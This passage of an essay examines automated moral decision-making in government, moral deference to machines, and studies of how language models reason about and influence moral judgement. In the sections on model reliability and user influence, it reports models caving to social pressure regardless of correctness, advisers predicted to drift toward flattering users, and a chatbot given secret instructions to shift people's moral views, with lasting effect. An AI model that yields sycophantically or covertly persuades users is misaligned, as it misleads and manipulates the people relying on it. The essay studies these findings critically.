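where *A* is the share of hidden problems that the algorithm group notices, *B* is the share that the other group notices, and 1 and 2 stand for the start and the end. Suppose the algorithm group falls from 80 to 65 percent and the other group from 80 to 75 percent. The algorithm's effect is then a fall of 10 percentage points, not 15, because some of the decline would have happened anyway. The Polish study had no second group, so it could not make this correction.

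The test could also help distinguish between the four losses. Caseworkers would be free to decide the invented cases using their own judgement, so a poor result could not be due to lack of permission. Comparing recruits with experienced staff would help separate skills that never developed from skills that had faded. If the algorithm group went back to deciding cases without it for a few months, a third round of invented cases would show whether the skill returned.

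Scoring the answers would be the hardest part, because moral questions have no answer key. Researchers could include some cases on which people with very different views agree, and ask assessors who don't know which participants used the algorithm to grade the reasons. They could also vary details that ought to be irrelevant, as Spamann and Klöhn did with their war crimes appeal. A caseworker might become more consistent but worse at noticing hidden problems, which is also part of moral skill.

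### Do people need to practise at work?

Vallor's conclusion allows that people may get moral practice elsewhere, and some people think they get plenty. Brian Green, who shares Vallor's worry, writes that most of moral life happens in everyday dealings with other people. Parents settle quarrels and friends forgive each other whether or not a computer assesses welfare claims. Automating government offices is therefore unlikely to leave people in general unable to tell right from wrong.

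Moral practice in private life may do less to preserve the skills officials need at work. Being a fair-minded parent doesn't teach someone how to weigh one stranger's hardship against a rule that protects thousands of others. Sympathy may carry over from home to work, but the ability to tell when a rule has gone wrong probably comes from applying it. The conversations with Claude also suggest that people ask machines about moral questions in their private lives, although so far few do so heavily.

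Another reply is that routine casework never trained moral skill well. One of Lipsky's overworked officials who refuses forty claims a day may mainly learn to stop thinking about the claimants. Aristotle likewise says that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. More practice might only have strengthened the biases of Amsterdam's caseworkers.

This objection is a good one, because practice builds skill only when it is the right kind of practice. But it supports automation only if the work that replaces the casework is better practice. Signing a computer's decisions in batches, as Cigna's doctors did, exercises judgement even less than rushed casework does. Instead of automating, the same agency could give its staff fewer cases and tell them what happened to the people they refused.

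The most hopeful reply is that people can save their judgement for hard cases by delegating easier ones to machines. Wood and Rebera (2026) make this argument in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, where they treat judgement as a limited resource. They write mainly about soldiers, but a tired caseworker has the same problem. They also warn that people may always delegate the same narrow task and lose that skill.

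Whether the time saved by software goes to hard cases depends on the institution. Suppose ten caseworkers handle 10,000 claims a year, and software takes over the 9,000 easiest. If the agency keeps all ten, each has 100 hard cases and ten times as long to spend on each one. If it keeps only one, that person has 1,000 hard cases and no more time per case than before, and the other nine get no practice. Vallor (2017), in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, doubts that institutions will choose well without pressure. Automation has eventually created new kinds of skilled work in the past, but Vallor argues that present economic and political conditions may break that pattern. Robodebt's designers didn't plan to give compliance officers more time for difficult files, since a main aim was to reduce the number of officers needed.

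## Is it wrong to defer to a machine that judges well?

Losing moral skill would matter less if machines judged better than the people they replaced. Suppose a machine's moral verdicts about what claimants are owed were right far more often than caseworkers' verdicts. There might still be something wrong with an official who simply adopted them. Philosophers use the term "moral deference" for holding a moral view because someone or something else holds it, without grasping the reasons. They were debating it before chatbots became common, mostly with friends and wise advisers in mind.

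### True beliefs without reasons

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills imagined a woman called Eleanor who has always enjoyed eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without thinking further. Nobody would object if she took her friend's word that animals can suffer, but many people feel that she should decide for herself whether to eat them.

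Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that someone in Eleanor's position may gain knowledge, but argues that they lack moral understanding, which Hills defines as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, including in similar cases. People develop these abilities through practice, and don't usually gain them from an answer given without reasons.

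Moral understanding helps people judge new cases. Hills also thinks morally worthy action depends on it, because such action means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because a friend told him to, he acts rightly, but Hills thinks his act has no moral worth. The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. A patient has a good reason to take a medicine on a doctor's advice, and Markovits thinks acting on moral advice can have moral worth in a similar way.

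David Enoch defends deference in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). Enoch argues that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong. If an expert is more likely than we are to be right, that duty can require us to defer. Enoch agrees that deference seems "fishy", and explains this by the emotions that normally accompany moral judgement. For example, we expect people to care about a suffering animal itself, and someone who only wants to do whatever is right may not.

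*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that philosophers have been misled by odd examples. In one, a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his suit. We are disturbed by his ignorance rather than by the call, which is the best thing he could do about it. Most moral advice is more ordinary. A couple planning a wedding might ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. They have good reason to trust the friend's judgement over their own, because they would benefit from the extra money. Sliwa adds that some people are better at recognising unfairness, as some doctors are better at reading X-rays, and that relying on them can help us learn.

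Hills and Sliwa disagree less than this suggests. Hills also thinks that people with biased or poor judgement should sometimes do as a better judge tells them, even though this falls short of an ideal. Howell similarly holds, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, that it would be better to reach a moral truth without deferring, but that the risk of acting wrongly might almost always outweigh this benefit.

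### A correct decision that nobody can explain

Suppose a caseworker called Ruth handles debts owed to a welfare office. A machine recommends that she collect £1,800 from a man called Ellis but write off an equal debt for his neighbour. Both recommendations are right. The office had warned Ellis that it was overpaying him, and he still has the money in savings. It had wrongly assured his neighbour that the money was hers, and she spent it on rent. But the machine doesn't give reasons for its recommendations, and Ruth hasn't looked for them. When Ellis asks why he has to pay, she can only tell him that the machine is usually right.

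Ruth lacks understanding in Hills's sense. She can't explain the decision, and she wouldn't know what to do about a third claimant whose warning letter went to an old address. But suppose that on her own she would wrong 20 of every 100 claimants, while the machine would wrong 5. If she insisted on using her own judgement, she would wrong 15 more of them for the sake of her moral development. Enoch's argument seems decisive here, at least about which verdict Ruth should follow.

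Ellis can also complain that nobody has told him why he must pay. If the warning on his file was meant for someone else, he can point this out only if he knows the decision depends on it. This complaint has nothing to do with Ruth's character, since a more virtuous caseworker who couldn't explain the decision would leave him no better off. In a talk called *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills considers whether someone who trusts moral testimony can "buck pass" requests for justification to the person who gave it. Ruth could send Ellis to a colleague who understood the decision, but a machine that produces only verdicts gives him no justification.

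*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can pass on moral understanding if it is cooperative instead of merely deferential. If the machine gave reasons, Ruth might read that Ellis had received a warning and kept the money, check the letter, and see for herself why this matters. She would then no longer be deferring. A language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but that matters less here because Ruth can check whether they are true and whether they justify the decision.

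### An adviser that uses your own values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a machine that would help people judge without imposing its values on them. It starts from the fact that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about animals may buy eggs because of a picture on the box, since nobody has time to research every farm. The adviser would learn the user's values by asking questions, gather the relevant facts, and rank the options by how well they fit those values. A panel of experts would add basic limits, such as never recommending theft.

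Users could still reject the advice. A committed utilitarian whose adviser recommended giving half their income to charity might give a third, or decide that they weren't a utilitarian after all. Giubilini and Savulescu think this would help people reconcile their principles with their judgements about particular cases.

In *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022), Liu and colleagues, including Vallor, doubt that people have a stable set of values for such an adviser to learn. People's priorities shift with context, and a single event, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, can change them. Liu and colleagues think some of this flexibility is useful because people need it to respond to new situations.

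Liu and colleagues also expect people to accept advice that suits them and ignore the rest, as people often do with scientific evidence. An adviser that learned from these reactions might gradually stop recommending anything unwelcome. They base this on general research in psychology and didn't test an adviser. But Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially distorting conversations more highly than usual, which is consistent with the prediction.

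Another option is a machine that only asks questions. Liu and colleagues think the "Socratic" assistant proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers may be better for developing moral character. It might ask Ruth whether she would still collect the debt if Ellis had never opened the letter. Answering would exercise the abilities Hills describes, but it would take longer than getting a verdict and might correct fewer of Ruth's mistakes. The machine could also steer her through its choice of questions.

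The adviser's main attraction, that it follows its user's own values, becomes a problem in a public office. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that Catholics and utilitarians could use different versions, which may be fine for choosing eggs. But Ellis's debt shouldn't depend on his caseworker's religion, so the office would have to choose the values itself. Liu and colleagues think medicine is more promising, because doctors already share the four principles of respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Even these leave room for disagreement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to weigh the four principles from a medical ethicist's answers, but couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

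### Sparrow's objection

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, rejects the idea of moral advice from machines. He imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma. With intensive treatment, Zack would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that can predict very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He follows its answer and sleeps well that night.

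Most of us would think Adam shallow, but not someone who used an app to calculate mortgage interest. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by arguing that moral problems belong to particular people. Anyone can work out the interest on a mortgage, but the decision about Zack is Adam's, and if he comes to regret it, he can't take comfort in having used the best app. Moral advice also gets its force partly from the adviser's life. A widow who once made the same decision can tell Adam something that a stranger reciting the same words can't. A machine hasn't lived a life and can't feel remorse, so Sparrow thinks it can offer moral guidance only in the way a book can.

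This explains well what is wrong with Adam, but applies less to Ruth. She decides on behalf of an institution, and any other caseworker should reach the same decision about Ellis. If the answer depended on Ruth's life history, Ellis would have good reason to complain. Sparrow also accepts that a book can help people see a problem more clearly, and a machine that showed Ruth the reasons for its answer would help her at least that much.

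Experience may still matter in a caseworker's job. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa objects that Hills's list of abilities can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A caseworker who has been in debt may see at once why a claimant stopped opening letters, even if she struggles to explain it.

### How well do language models reason morally?

The argument so far has assumed that the machine's verdicts are reliable. Researchers disagree about how close today's language models come to that.

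One approach is to mark a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. MoReBench, a 2025 test, has 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, philosophers wrote a marking scheme listing the points a good analysis should include. Leading models covered only about 60 to 75 percent of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison unfair, because the philosophers had written marking schemes while the models had written essays. They asked models to write marking schemes too, and checked how many of the philosophers' points these contained. The table gives results for four of the seven models on 100 dilemmas, with important points counting for more.

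| Model | Philosophers' points in its essays | Philosophers' points in its marking schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

The models also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar conclude that language models reason about morality much better than earlier research suggested. The results do show that models rarely overlook an important consideration, which could be very useful to a caseworker in a hurry. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at this task. Listing considerations therefore seems to be the easy part, and Ruth's difficulty is deciding which matters most.

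Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own rule against being too specific. GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average essay score of 13 models, including those two, then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent. Some increase was likely, since broader criteria are easier to meet. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that this kind of marking can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning. No philosophers wrote essays for comparison, so nobody knows whether a human expert would score above or below 70 percent.

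Another approach is to test whether a model's judgement stays the same when the moral conflict does. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) varied how each story was told without changing its moral conflict. The four models' judgements were fairly stable under superficial changes but highly sensitive to the point of view. This is worrying for a welfare office, where a claimant's letter and an investigator's report may describe the same events.

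*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether nine models would change their answers under pressure, when told that experts or most people preferred the other answer. On factual questions, strong pressure led the models to correct 40 percent of their wrong answers and abandon 32 percent of their right ones. On moral questions both figures were about 37 percent, so the models gave in about equally often whether the pressure was helpful or misleading.

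That finding calls for some caution because, before any pressure, the models agreed with the test's moral answers only 50.3 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A model that can't tell which answer the test counts as right will yield at the same rate whether it is pushed toward that answer or away from it. The low score may reflect a problem with the questions as well as with the models, which included older ones such as GPT-4o. Still, a caseworker who wrote "my manager thinks he should pay" might get a different answer from one who didn't.

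### People follow the advice anyway

People tend to think highly of moral advice from machines. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by people on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. These ratings show that people find the advice convincing, but not whether it is right.

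Bad advice can be convincing too. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, ChatGPT gave arguments sometimes for and sometimes against, depending on how they worded the question. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, a bystander can save the five by diverting the trolley towards one person. In the other, the bystander can save them by pushing a large stranger into its path.

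The advice changed people's judgements in both versions and reversed the majority view in the second. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. Yet 80 percent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The researchers analysed only the 767 people who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice, and less attentive users might be harder to influence.

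Later experiments found similar effects. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, though it didn't affect every kind of decision. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes last. Fifty-three people rated how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings.

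When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although that result comes from only 26 people. Ratings barely moved after neutral conversations. People found the two chatbots equally convincing, so they probably hadn't noticed the attempt to persuade them.

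These changes are hard to interpret because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift the same way when people answer the same question twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this explanation, but a larger study that randomly chose which way the chatbot pushed would be more convincing. The chatbot also had a small and inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, which is closer to what officials decide.

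These experiments weaken the case for deference in practice. Enoch's argument requires an adviser more reliable than we are, and we need a way to recognise one. People in Krügel and colleagues' experiment followed ChatGPT's advice, even though its advice would have been the opposite if someone had worded the question differently.

### Many officials and few models

Even if each official did better by consulting a model, the system as a whole might do worse. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn of a "monoculture of advice", in which many people rely on the same few models and their decisions become more alike than their own values would make them.

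Suppose three people sit on an appeal panel and decide by majority. If each is wrong with probability *e*, and their mistakes are independent, the panel is wrong with probability

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

Suppose a panel of three decides by majority vote. If each member is wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the panel is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If all three instead follow the same model, which is wrong 5 percent of the time, each member makes half as many mistakes, but the panel makes nearly twice as many because all three are wrong at once. Real panel members share training and prejudices, so their mistakes aren't fully independent and the loss would be smaller.

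Disagreement among caseworkers shows which cases are difficult. If they reach different conclusions about claimants who never opened their letters, a manager may realise that the rule should be reviewed. If they all ask the same model, they may agree without anyone having thought about the question. The prevailing view may also be wrong, as it once was about slavery, and a model that reproduces it could make dissent rarer. A company could change how thousands of officials judge such cases by updating one model.

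Nobody has shown that this is happening in government. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno stress that there is little evidence that people hand over important decisions, and that different models, different questions and distrust could keep views varied. They do cite experiments in creative work in which AI improved each person's output but made different people's work more alike.

A defender of shared models can reply that the law already seeks uniformity. Governments write manuals so that caseworkers in different towns will treat Ellis the same way, and higher courts overrule lower ones partly for the same reason. Few people would want his debt to depend on which official opened his file. Human institutions can share mistakes too. The Dutch Council of State held to its harsh reading of the childcare law for years without relying on an algorithm.

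The reply is good where the law is settled. Where it isn't, as with South Dakota's vague standard in the road accident case, appeal courts need competing readings to choose between. The Dutch court could reverse itself in 2019 because parents kept bringing cases that challenged its reading. It might have heard fewer challenges if the parents' lawyers had all started from the same model's reading of the law.

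## Which decisions should stay with people?

For officials and lawyers to keep questioning the law, governments have to leave some decisions to them. The proposed principles for choosing these decisions are based on the stakes, whether the question is one of fact or value, whether the decision expresses blame or respect, and who has the democratic authority to make it.

Accuracy matters most when the stakes are high. This complicates the simplest view, which is that people should make the decisions that can do the most harm, especially harm that nobody can undo. If a machine wrongly jails fewer people than judges do, a defendant facing jail has more reason to want the machine than a driver facing a small fine does.

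Another view is that machines should handle questions of fact and people should handle questions of value. Most decisions involve both, as Amsterdam's threshold did, so this rule works better for dividing up a decision than for assigning all of it to one side.

Some decisions also send a message. In his 1965 essay *The Expressive Function of Punishment*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses a community's condemnation, while a penalty such as a parking ticket does not. A machine might calculate a suitable prison sentence, but it isn't a member of the community and doesn't disapprove of anyone. A judge who read out the machine's sentence would be condemning the offender only if the judge agreed with it.

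Democratic legitimacy depends on who has the right to decide, even if someone else would decide better. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that officials get their authority from a chain of people, each answerable to the next, that ends with elected politicians. An AI system can't be part of this chain, because its operators can rewrite it at will and the threat of punishment doesn't reliably restrain it. They would still let agencies use AI if people remain accountable for every decision it affects, staff can check its output, and it doesn't weaken the agency's faithfulness to the law or its long-term stability. That stability depends partly on officials having different moral outlooks, since some will question an instruction that others would accept.

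### Danaher on rule by algorithm

John Danaher, who argued that some responsibility gaps might be welcome, is more worried about legitimacy. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
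2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces their opportunities to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise assumes that good results are not enough for legitimacy. For example, a court would not be legitimate if it obtained accurate evidence by treating witnesses cruelly. Danaher also draws on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that even if experts know best, they can't expect other people to obey them for reasons those people can't understand. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose. If software selects people for tax audits, citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses.

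Danaher supports the second premise by pointing to trade secrets, models that learn their own rules, and programs that many teams have built on top of other programs. He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. They can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and they may be less biased than officials.

Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. Reviewers can't properly assess a system that nobody understands, and if only specialists understand it, citizens have to defer to the specialists. He also considers giving every citizen an AI assistant to interpret the government's algorithms. But in chess teams of a person and a computer, top players could be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too often. A citizen with an assistant might likewise do best by obeying it.

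His argument is strongest against secret or very complex systems, such as COMPAS, and weaker against a published points system whose scores anyone can recalculate. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity is illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate people's rights or its own obligations to them. On this view, Ellis, who received an automated demand to repay £1,800, has a complaint if he can't contest the decision, but not merely because the software is complicated.

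Schmitz and Bryson add that officials can often check a result without knowing how a system produced it. If software lists where two documents disagree, a person can read both and see whether the list is right. This is much harder with a risk score, because nobody can look at one defendant and tell whether a 60 percent chance of reoffending was correct.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

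European law already restricts fully automated decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that there is no good general justification for a right to have a person decide. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers several possible grounds for it:

- Accuracy doesn't justify the right, because algorithms often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks that both can do.
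- Dignity may favour the machine. A hurried official may humiliate someone by going through their failings, or simply dislike them.
- Mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it.
- People may know something that the machine doesn't, but adding a human reviewer can create more errors than it corrects.

Huq illustrates the problem of missing information with the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq accepts that this was a serious wrong, but thinks such cases can mislead us, because what matters is the number of wrongful decisions across the whole system. He would give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects privacy, equality and fair procedure.

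Huq limits the argument for machine decisions to frequent decisions with enough past data for good predictions, such as welfare and bail, and excludes many matters that courts now settle at trial. These limits may not last, because they depend on what machines can do, and Huq wrote before language models could read a case file and draft a ruling.

In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese supports Huq and predicts that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision. He notes a possible exception for fundamental value choices. This exception could be large, because so many decisions about benefits, sentences and treatment depend on such choices. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object more generally to defending machines by pointing to human flaws. They argue that this defence overlooks the special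 emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

Counting wrongful decisions also works better for background checks than for mercy, because nobody can tally correct answers for mercy or, in Moor's example, for grading. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees with Huq that the right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, but wants the law to find other ways to give people some control.

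### A parking fine, a custody dispute and a hospital bed

The table shows who would decide three cases under each principle. In the hospital case, two patients need the last bed in intensive care.

| | Parking fine | Custody dispute | Hospital bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stakes** | Machine | Person, unless a machine does better | Person, unless a machine does better |
| **Fact or value** | Machine, except for excuses | Machine may help with facts, judge weighs them | Machine predicts survival, people set priorities |
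| **Blame or respect** | Machine | Judge | Machine or person |
| **Democratic legitimacy** | Machine, under a published rule | Judge | Public body sets the rule, hospital applies it |

The principles all allow the parking fine to be automated, because a camera can establish that a car stayed too long, the fine expresses little blame, and voters can remove the councillors who set it. A person still needs to consider the excuse of a driver who overstayed because a passenger had a heart attack.

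Most considerations favour leaving custody disputes to a judge. If only the stakes mattered, a court should switch to a machine once it chose better homes for children, but that would be very difficult to show because nobody sees how a child would have fared with the other parent. Better predictions would not satisfy someone who thinks a parent deserves a hearing from a person who can understand what losing a child means. There is also a democratic reason to keep the judge. Legislatures commonly tell courts to do what is best for the child and leave judges to work out what that means, so a company whose model did this for every family would in effect be writing family law.

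The principles conflict most sharply over which patient should get a hospital bed. The high stakes might be a reason to have an experienced doctor choose at the bedside. But the doctor's choice would depend partly on personal views about whether to favour the younger patient, the one more likely to survive or the one who arrived first. Democratic legitimacy is a reason to settle that question publicly in advance and apply the same rule to everyone. Using a formula might also show the patients more equal respect than leaving the choice to a doctor who likes one of them more than the others.

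Someone has to set the rule, someone or something has to apply it, and someone has to hear the exceptions, so asking whether a person or a machine should decide is too crude. A machine can apply the rule for allocating the bed even if only people should set it.

### What the public accepts

People seem to dislike machines making moral decisions. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of this aversion, covering driving, law, medicine and war, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). The aversion remained even when the machine's decision turned out well, and was partly due to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried several remedies, including limiting the machine to giving advice, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

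*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people object less when a machine only enforces rules that someone else has made. In one experiment, participants read about a bank that used either an AI or a human executive to check that it followed ethical rules. On average, they rated the bank 5.24 out of 7 with the AI and 4.21 with the executive. They also thought the AI was less likely than the executive to have ulterior motives.

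In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put money before ethics. They expected the AI's advantage to disappear, but it stayed about the same. This result doesn't fit their explanation well, although participants still suspected the executive of worse motives than the AI.

In the last experiment, which compared the two roles directly, participants were more willing to let an AI enforce a clothing company's labour rules than decide what the rules should be, but on average they leaned slightly towards a human for both. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers favoured the AI, the average was 46.9 for enforcing the rules and 34.5 for making them. Participants read a reminder that the company could profit by cheating, so the results may not apply to a welfare office.

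Public acceptance matters because people may refuse to cooperate with a system they distrust, but deferring to public opinion can lead to worse decisions. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes after pressure from residents. With people making the decisions instead, the city found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

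### Deciding before seeing the score

If officials are to keep judging, they could record their own view before seeing the software's answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in a small study of veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so they were not necessarily more accurate. Answering first didn't slow them down, but this may not hold for officials, because reading a case file takes much longer than reading an X-ray.

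AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan for a system that would read the hearing transcript in appeals over unemployment benefits and recommend a decision, which a human referee would then review. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Referees would have a good reason to agree with the recommendation, because they could then simply sign the document. If they disagreed, they would have to revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

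Recording a view first in every case would use up most of the time saved. Suppose instead that referees did this in a random tenth of cases, taking the full three hours for each. The average would be 22.5 minutes per case, and the agency would learn how often its referees and software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

### A route for exceptions

An agency could also let officials depart from the algorithm in unusual cases. Huq cites several criminal justice studies, two of them on probation officers, in which such departures made predictions of reoffending less accurate. He also reports that after the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges increased sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Some of these departures may have been deliberate mercy, like the Virginia judges'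 leniency towards the young, but larger racial disparities are hard to defend that way.

In those cases, officials decided when to override the algorithm. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for giving the affected person a right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions. This seems more promising because someone like Taylor can supply a fact that the machine lacks. The evidence on officials' overrides doesn't show how well such a right would work.

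The main drawbacks of allowing exceptions are the staff time required and unequal access, because people who are ill or afraid may never complain. The office should record why it granted each exception and change the rule when the same reason keeps coming up, which Robodebt's officials failed to do.

### Practice without the machine

Officials could keep their skills by deciding some cases entirely without software. The best evidence on which skills need such practice comes from aviation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual control was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation was on did better. If casework is similar, following the reasoning in every case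 may matter as much as occasionally deciding one without software.

If the machine is better at deciding claims, letting staff practise on real ones will wrong some claimants unnecessarily. With the error rates in Ruth's example, an office that set aside 100 claims a year for practice would wrong about 15 more people than if the machine decided those claims. Staff could practise on closed files instead, which would take only their time, but they may be less careful when their answers don't affect anyone.

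### Letting the public choose the weights

Members of the public can help officials and programmers choose an algorithm's values. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients who are incompatible with their willing donors swap donors. A computer looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several combinations may tie. For example, one patient-donor pair may be able to swap with either of two others, leaving one patient without a transplant.

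The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients should and shouldn't affect priority. They most often named age, health problems linked to behaviour, and general health, although the instructions had given age as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients, two at a time, and chose who should get a kidney. Each person judged all 28 possible pairs, which gave 8,092 choices in total.

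To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient *i* a score *pᵢ* such that

probability of choosing *i* over *j* = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices. Only their ratios matter, so the researchers set the highest to 1.

| | Aged 30 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 1.000 | 0.070 |
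| Rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.024 |
| Drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.103 | 0.011 |
| Drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.003 |

The model predicts that people would choose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank over the one with past cancer 81 percent of the time (1 / 1.236). This doesn't mean that people thought saving the first patient was four times as important, so Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. The computer found the largest possible number of transplants, then compared the combinations that achieved it and chose the one with the highest total score.

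In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 percent of patients found a match with or without the weights. Every type of patient had about the same chance without the weights, but with them the top-ranked type found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type. The change mainly affected pairs that were already hard to match, such as those with a blood type O patient. When the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed. Even when weights are used only to break ties, a tiny difference between them can decide who misses out.

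Surveying people's views cost only about $374 in payments to participants. Freedman and colleagues recruited people online and say that doctors, patients and donors should take part too, so a real exchange would need to spend far more. Public choice doesn't guarantee a fair result. These participants penalised past drinking, which many doctors would not want to do. The survey also made them pick one patient each time, so they could not say that both had an equal claim and that the exchange should draw lots.
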